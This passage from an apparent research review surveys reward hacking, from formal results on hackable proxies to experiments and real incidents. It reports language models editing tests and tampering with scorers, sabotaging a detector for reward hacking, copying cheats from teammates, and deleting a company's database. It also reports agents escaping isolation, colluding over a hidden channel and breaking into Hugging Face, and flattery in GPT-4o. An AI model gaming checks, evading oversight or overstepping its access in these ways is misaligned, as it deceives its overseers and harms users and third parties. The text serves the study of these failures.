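Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example where very large errors are fairly common and occur mostly when the goal is low, so strong optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when such errors are rarer, because the errors that do occur are a stronger sign of a low goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) instead describes a steady decline from useless to harmful as very large errors become more likely. The example shows that developers would need to know how errors relate to the goal as well as how large they get. Majka and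 El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

### When nobody can game a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however anyone optimises them. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

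where *J* is the total reward a policy can expect. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

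The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. It scores 1.9 on the proxy, and its work is worth 2.9 to its owner. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen, its proxy score rises to 2 while the value to its owner falls to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a system can choose any probability for each action, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. If the system must choose from a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy outside these two cases always exists. This guarantee is modest, because the proxy might differ from the true reward only by giving equal value to two policies that the true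 reward values differently.

The paper acknowledges that its definition is very strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy can be hackable merely because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. The paper also stresses that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition based on a reference policy, such as a model's behaviour before reward training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the 100-unit example with (20, 80) as the reference, the proxy is not hackable in this sense if something stops the system moving more than 75 units into *x*, because people end up better off than they began. It is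 still hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because value falls as *x* rises from 50 to 75.

The weaker definition makes guarantees easier to prove. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a proxy repaired with feedback can't leave people worse off than the reference policy would. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against all proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, rather than a single one, so it can protect only against errors small enough to preserve that correlation. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats long-windedness, flattery and tampering with tests as different ways of exploiting the same gap between the proxy and the true reward.

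### How much a safe objective must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem that quantifies how much designers would have to specify. They study objectives that score only outcomes, which they call *consequentialist*. This excludes training a system to imitate what people do.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective would do all it could to rearrange the world to match, and because it is so competent, people would probably not survive. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between those two levels.

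For a very capable system to stay above the threshold *V*<sup>†</sup>, its objective must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^{\dagger} \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

*V̄* is the value of optimising an arbitrary objective, and σ̄ is how much that value varies. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how different the two numbers are when we treat them as the probabilities of two biased coins, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. A small *p* makes the objective much longer because the designer needs to describe many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be impossible.

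The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, *V̄* + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. The objective then needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than the text a language model trains on. Marklund and colleagues expect the objective of an agent that maintains a company's software to need far more. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

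The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, a system that had learned that a blackout is bad in one town would have to learn it again for the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and argue that clustering doesn't help much if the outcomes in a cluster are about equally hard to achieve. But a broad cluster such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" can usually be achieved in one way or another. Language models can judge ordinary outcomes, as Barnett emphasised, and this might let designers specify such clusters with little effort.

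They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information an objective can carry, some objective within that limit, optimised to some restricted degree, does better than a system that knows nothing. This requires a mild condition, that some of the best ignorant policies turn out better than others. Designers can't learn from the theorem which objective to choose or how much to optimise it.

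### Unlimited optimisation, fixed objectives and no correction

The proofs rest on several assumptions that are doubtful for real systems. For one thing, optimisation always stops somewhere. In the 100-unit example, a system that ran out of time at (70, 30) would leave people better off than before. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies ways of choosing among a model's answers by a proxy score. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as the proxy is optimised harder or changes direction exactly once. Developers who can measure the true reward on a sample could look for the turning point and stop there. But a more capable system may reach that point much sooner, so a limit that was safe for one model may be too loose for the next.

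Developers also restrict optimisation by penalising a language model for straying from its behaviour before reward training. This can fail if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that, in this case, there is a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy score, a low penalty and a low true reward. Such a policy can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an output whose proxy score is far too high.

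In practice, developers revise objectives. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix a failure once they have found it. They imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An engineer could forbid both tricks but might discover the next one only through a blackout. Correction also fails if the system can get around it, as the Outcome Pump got around the Regret Button.

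The theorems about robots and catastrophe also assume that a system pursues the objective somebody specified, so they concern outer misalignment. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". But a model trained on an objective may pursue something else, as the robot that learned to go under windows did.

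## Experiments on trained systems

The vacuum robot and the system with 100 units to divide are hypothetical, so their inventors decide what they do. Researchers have also trained real systems and recorded how those systems behaved. In the older experiments, the researchers knew exactly what the system earned rewards for, so they could usually tell an outer failure from an inner one. This is harder with the language models of 2025 and 2026, because outsiders rarely know which rewards a developer used.

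### Boats, falling creatures and lists

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by *reinforcement learning*, trial and error guided by rewards. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the goal of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the points would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

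This is outer misalignment in a working system, with targets in place of dust. In the post for Google DeepMind (2020) that defined specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues explain it as a side effect of *reward shaping*, which means giving rewards on the way to a goal to make a task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if the rewards depend on progress in the right way. Suppose each position *s* has a value Φ(*s*), such as the distance along the course, and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns

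$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If a boat earns 10 points for advancing ten metres and loses 10 for drifting back ten metres, a full circle earns nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding rewards of this kind doesn't change which behaviour is best. The targets in the lagoon, by contrast, gave points again on every lap, so a boat could keep scoring by circling.

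Similar failures are common in programs that evolve designs by varying them at random and keeping the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues released in 2018, collects anecdotes about such failures. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on how fast they moved. He hoped they would learn to walk, but some grew tall and stiff and gained speed by falling over. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a program from 1998 that was supposed to land aircraft gently. It applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator, which recorded the force as zero and awarded a perfect score.

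In one anecdote from the 2018 collection, the biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed the fast ones. Before long, the population consisted of organisms that stopped reproducing under the test conditions and reproduced quickly everywhere else. The organisms were not aware of the test, but selection on it was enough to produce behaviour that looks like deceptive alignment from the outside.

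Krakovna and colleagues also keep a public list of specification gaming, which had about 60 cases by 2020. In one, a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings was meant to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The list shows that the outer gap occurs with many kinds of system and score. Like the tales of wishes, it can't show how often this happens, because people submit surprising failures and not systems that did what their designers intended.

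### A coin at the end of the level

To isolate the inner gap, researchers need a correct score. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, their agents still dodged the enemies skilfully but often went past the coin to the end of the level, much as the window robot drove to the window.

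The success rate alone may not show whether an agent is pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels. It got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent wasn't looking for the coin and often ran straight past it. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Their agents did slightly better than that, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

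Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce agents that went for coins anywhere. However, the researchers knew which two goals had been confounded in training, and a developer who doesn't know this has to guess what to vary.

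The learning method can also affect which goal a system learns from the same reward. *CoinRun* describes a second algorithm that trained on the same levels and kept learning on the new ones without rewards. It learned to go for the coin.

### Over-optimised reward models

In a study presented in 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training pushes a language model too hard towards a high score from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. Using people would have required a huge number of judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on answers that the gold model had labelled, optimised a language model against a small reward model, and checked the results with the gold one.

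The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell. Let *d* measure how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour (the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). If the system simply generates *n* answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

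where α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. The peak is at *d* = α/2β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best choice is to pick from about 150 answers, which gives a gold score of 1. Picking from 22,000 answers gives 0.75. Reinforcement learning produced a curve of a slightly different shape that also rose and fell.

The reason the value rises and falls in the 100-unit example also applies to real networks. The experiment isolates the outer gap, because the language model did get better at what it was optimised for. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. But the gold model is itself a network, and people may notice faults that its scores don't reflect or be fooled by answers that it scores low.

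### Chess games and research tasks

People mostly instruct language models in words, so the next experiments changed the request instead of the reward. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told models to beat a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which are *reasoning models* trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, often tampered with the game instead of playing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this only when the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

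This design tests whether a model fills in the conditions that a request leaves out. It is weak evidence of anything worse, because the request didn't forbid tampering, the models had little chance of winning honestly, and a person in the same position might have taken the task for a puzzle about computer security.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found models cheating without trying to provoke it. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or subverting the set-up of a task. The models' output correctly identified this as something users didn't want, and disavowed cheating when asked, much as models in the loophole experiments could correctly define "some". The o3 model cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at one set of METR's tasks and in 30.4% of its attempts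 at another, where it could read the scoring code.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR mainly uses the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

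### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR had to decide case by case what counted as cheating. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making honest success impossible. They started with existing programming tasks, each with a description and a set of automatic tests, and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the description. In one task, the right answer to a counting problem is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In other tasks, two tests require different answers from the same code. The researchers instructed models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions.

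GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks adapted from real software projects that had been made impossible to pass without cheating by changing one expected answer in the tests. It passed 54% when the tests contradicted each other, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one changed answer. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that behaved differently during tests. Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating.

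The wording of the request might explain the chess games, but it can't explain these results in the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause is outer or inner misalignment. Perhaps the developer rewarded any code that passed its tests, a few of which were faulty, and the model learned exactly what was rewarded, like the robot that empties its bag. Or perhaps every training test was sound, so that "solve the problem" and "make the tests pass" earned the same rewards, and the model learned the second, like the robot that goes to the window.

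Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, came closer to the cause by comparing models before and after training. They used four pairs of openly available models, in which the second had been made from the first with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code. They tested each pair in eight settings, including:

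- a customer service agent that can withhold a link to a rating form from angry customers
- a sales agent that can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales
- a data entry agent that has to summarise an article, but finds that the file is empty

All four later models gamed their tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Few of the settings looked like the training tasks, so the models must have carried something over from training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't determine whether it was a habit of cheating that training had rewarded or a general style of reasoning. Some of the increase came from greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes got too little done in the data entry task to have a chance to cheat.

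The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. All six models they compared cheated somewhat more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. If cheating were a careless reflex, more reasoning should have reduced it. However, each model did cheat less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

### What else a model learns from cheating

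In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model started to misbehave in ways that earned no reward at about the same time as it learned to cheat on its training tasks. They had given the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. When the researchers asked the model to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, for example, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time.

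The cheating was an outer failure because the reward favoured it, while the sabotage was an inner failure because nothing in the training rewarded it. MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training but added a line to the prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The tasks and rewards hadn't changed, so what the model learned from a reward must have depended partly on how the rewarded behaviour was described in the prompt. The selection example doesn't suggest this effect, because genes have no equivalent of a prompt.

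The researchers supplied the documents and deliberately chose exploitable tasks, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. It is still a better existence proof for claims about AI than human evolution is, because the researchers trained a language model with a method that developers use.

A year later, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating could also spread among models with no further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a language model, on problems from *ImpossibleBench*. The instructions forbade the agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to abort and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code,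 which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it held only honest work.

Vaid then placed a set number of accepted cheats in the file and compared three OpenAI models:

| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
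| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time without any example because one sentence in the team's instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they saw this sentence. Agents in teams that had an empty file and didn't see the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

The label on a cheat affected how often agents copied it, even when the code was identical. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, as it does when people see others break a rule and get away with it. The file also showed agents a passing program that they might not have found themselves,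 which would explain why many copied a cheat marked as rejected.

On the permission reading, the agents had two specified objectives, a written rule against cheating and a label that rewarded it. This put them in much the same position as Kerr's insurance clerks. The specification is then partly at fault, and Vaid advises labeling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

Vaid also tested how far the cheating would spread. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It stayed at 12% when honest agents warned the others that the test was faulty. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of the agents that saw both a warning and an accepted cheat went on to cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on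 a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The agents' parameters never changed, so seeing a cheat could not permanently alter their goals.

### Whether the tests invite cheating

One objection to these experiments is that they encourage cheating and then measure how many models cheat. A model given an impossible test can only fail or break a rule, and many users do want their tests to pass.

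Zhong and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this complaint. They gave models short problems whose tests conflicted with the descriptions. The loosest of their four prompts asked models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed the tests was obeying half of a contradictory request. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under this prompt, and removing the words about passing the tests left both rates above 85%. The strictest prompt, which told models to stop and explain any flaw, reduced GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. Most of GPT-5's cheating under the loose prompts therefore looks like a guess about priorities that a clear instruction could correct. The cheating by o3 is harder to excuse because it continued a third of the time despite that instruction.

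Models also cheat less when they can decline a task. Zhong and colleagues let them hand a faulty task from a real software project back to a person, and GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate hardly changed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data entry task they couldn't do. Every model except xAI's Grok 4 then invented a summary less than 3% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 7% of the time. Giving models such an option is useful, but it works only for problems that the writer of the instructions has thought of.

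In large projects it can be unclear what an honest programmer would do. Claude Opus 4.1 followed one faulty test and said the software had to stay compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Tests in real projects often record requirements missing from the description, so a programmer might reasonably trust the test. Some of GPT-5's 54% may come from this kind of confusion.

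A few of the eight settings from 2026 are more doubtful. In one, the model learned from the prompt that the grader would give the most points to a particular wrong answer, and it isn't obvious what a cooperative person should do with that information. Two others compare how a model treats two kinds of customer or email and count any negative difference as zero, so a model that treats both alike will sometimes get a positive score by chance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some settings may be ambiguous, but point out that at least one model had a low rate of cheating in most of them. This shows that a model could work out what was wanted, but not that the models that cheated had done so.

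Other studies rely less on planted traps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks with shortcuts like those in ordinary work, such as skipping a step that checks the result. METR's tasks weren't traps, and neither was the July 2026 cybersecurity test during which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. But the complaint is right about how to read the numbers. A rate of 54% on impossible tasks measures a model's behavior when it can't succeed honestly, and most everyday tasks can be done honestly.

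Less artificial tests have the opposite weakness, because somebody has to recognise the cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was very good at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and that extra hidden tests added little. But when Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to spot cheats the researchers already knew about, the models caught 86–89% on short problems and only 42–65% in larger projects. If nobody catches the subtler cheats, a model that cheats subtly will appear to cheat less than it does. The US standards agency NIST advises evaluators to think about loopholes in their own tasks, as developers already have to do in training.

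### How much models differ

Recent models cheat at very different rates, although their developers all use reinforcement learning on imperfect scores, which suggests that optimising an imperfect score doesn't always produce a cheat. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public comparison called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Its announcement said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had much higher rates, 50.9% and 62.8%. The announcement doesn't mention GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two sets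 of figures may come from slightly different versions of the results. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also does private testing for AI developers.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, had published its own comparison, CheatBench, in October. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the second-lowest rate, 39%, so any OpenAI model in the comparison must have cheated at least that often, whereas an OpenAI model came first in Gray Swan's test. The versions may differ, but a model's rank depends a good deal on what the test contains.

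The studies of teams disagree in a similar way. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found the reverse for slightly older models. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often in that study than GPT-5.5 did. Most of the openly available models in the study hardly copied cheats at all, but a low rate can mean that a model lacks the skill to imitate a cheat. A lack of skill wouldn't explain Claude Opus 5.5's reports, because a model has to understand a fault to report it.

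Even with these disagreements, a difference between 0.8% and 62.8% on the same scenarios is too large to be noise. It suggests that cheating depends heavily on developers' choices, such as how carefully they repair exploitable training tasks and what they tell a model about cheating in their prompts. This fits Skalse and colleagues' point that a system won't necessarily hack a hackable proxy. Developers may find it nearly impossible to close the outer gap completely, but they seem able to stop models from exploiting most of the part these tests measure.

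More capable models don't seem to cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. By the end of 2026, some of the most capable models had the lowest cheating rates. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, Rogero (2026) argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Both could be true, because a model might cheat less often but be harder to catch when it does.

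A model may also have a low rate because it has learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that its developers test for, rather than to do what its users want. The two look the same in a test that resembles the training. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can teach models to evade their monitors. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh the results against signs that the model can tell when it is in a test. Vaid's experiments suggest that tests of a model working alone are also a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

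## Reports from systems in use

Researchers running an experiment choose the task and can repeat it. When something goes wrong outside an experiment, people usually notice the damage first, and then have to work out what somebody asked the system to do, what it did and why. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much can stay uncertain afterwards. Three happened in products or at work, and two happened in AI companies' security tests that reached real computers belonging to other people.

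### Flattery that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

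This looks like outer misalignment. A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The signal was still informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. As with the 100 units, some weight on approval may have helped and more did harm. But each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately, so the combination may have been the problem.

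The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for flattery, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it. The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Kerr's insurance clerks would likewise have passed an audit that counted letters of complaint. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

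### A gym class, a database and a supposed simulation

Somebody in Australia asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency, writes that the gym's software displayed booking limits but didn't enforce them, so the assistant booked further ahead than the rules allowed. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled a stranger's reservation.

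The request was the specified objective, and it left out a condition that most people would think too obvious to mention, just as an instruction to a robot might leave out the vase in its path. But the person who lost out was not the user. If the user was pleased, the assistant served its user and wronged someone else, which is a failure of what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment. It is also unclear whether the assistant recognised that someone would lose a place.

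In April 2026 an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem, tried to solve it, and deleted the company's database and all the backups. Schneier and Raghavan treat this, like the gym booking, as a task completed in an unwanted way. The agent may have deleted the database to get past an obstacle, in which case it used a harmful means, like the golem. But their one-sentence account doesn't rule out that the agent thought it was deleting a spare copy, a mistake it would have avoided if it had known more about the company's computers. In either case, the damage would have been smaller if the agent had had no control over the backups.

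In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real organisations during security tests. Zhu explains that the agents were told they were in a simulation but had access to real systems by mistake. One model noticed evidence that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise, and carried on. The people who set up the test were responsible for the false premise, but a careful person with the same doubts would have stopped to ask.

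Its training may have contributed. If nearly every target in training was simulated, "attack the target" and "attack the target if it is simulated" would have earned the same rewards, just as "go where the dust is" and "go under the window" did in the show flats. This is a guess, and a simple error of judgement would also explain the behaviour.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this kind of work, and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. In July 2026 the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and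 into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

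Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs have this unintended problem. Within hours, agents had found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published description of the test and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

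OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents' efforts to satisfy the imagined check did not improve their scores.

The instructions allowed the use of only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so a badly worded request can't explain the cheating. Training is a likelier cause. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, an internal research model, and that the training then reinforced it. The rewards favoured cheating, so to that extent this was an outer failure.

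Other behaviour is harder to trace to a reward. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but apparently agreed after others pressed it to keep a promise. OpenAI trains some models to cooperate on shared tasks, and believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, this part of the incident resembles goal misgeneralisation.

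### The version with the stolen answers

Most people heard a simpler story. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database and were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compared the incident with Midas and the sorcerer's broom. In their account, the AI took its goal of a high score literally and broke into another company to steal the answers. They gave the same account in an essay that Schneier posted in September.

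By then Wijk and colleagues had concluded that the agents in the attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal an answer key. They had a language model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was gaining recruits fastest. It labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. An agent could have several motives, and some may have wanted the records for something other than finding a solution. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

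OpenAI published its own findings on the same day and still called looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. So the popular version is partly true, but it leaves out that most of the agents already had their flags. The genie comparison makes this omission easy to miss. A genie obeys the letter of a wish, whereas these agents broke a rule stated plainly in the instructions. An agent optimizing for its literal score, with accurate information about how OpenAI calculated it, would have submitted the flag and stopped.

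The difference matters for prevention. People who hear about a wish granted to the letter will suggest wording the wish more carefully, and people who hear about stolen answers will suggest securing the answers. Neither fix would have stopped agents that ignored the wording and were looking for something else.

Fortune also wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but according to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat. This is close to Bensinger's point that a genie might understand its instructions and not care. OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused. The evidence is the agents' written reasoning, which may not be accurate.

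The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential material. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. Agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that Sol may have made the agents look more honest, or better coordinated, than they were.

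### Why 3,607 complaints don't make a rate

Most failures are never investigated. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* is a website that gathers complaints about AI agents from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and from Hacker News, LessWrong and X. A language model sorts the complaints into categories. The published set contains 3,607 complaints, excluding those from X and any that the model classified with less than 90% confidence. A complaint can have several labels, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.
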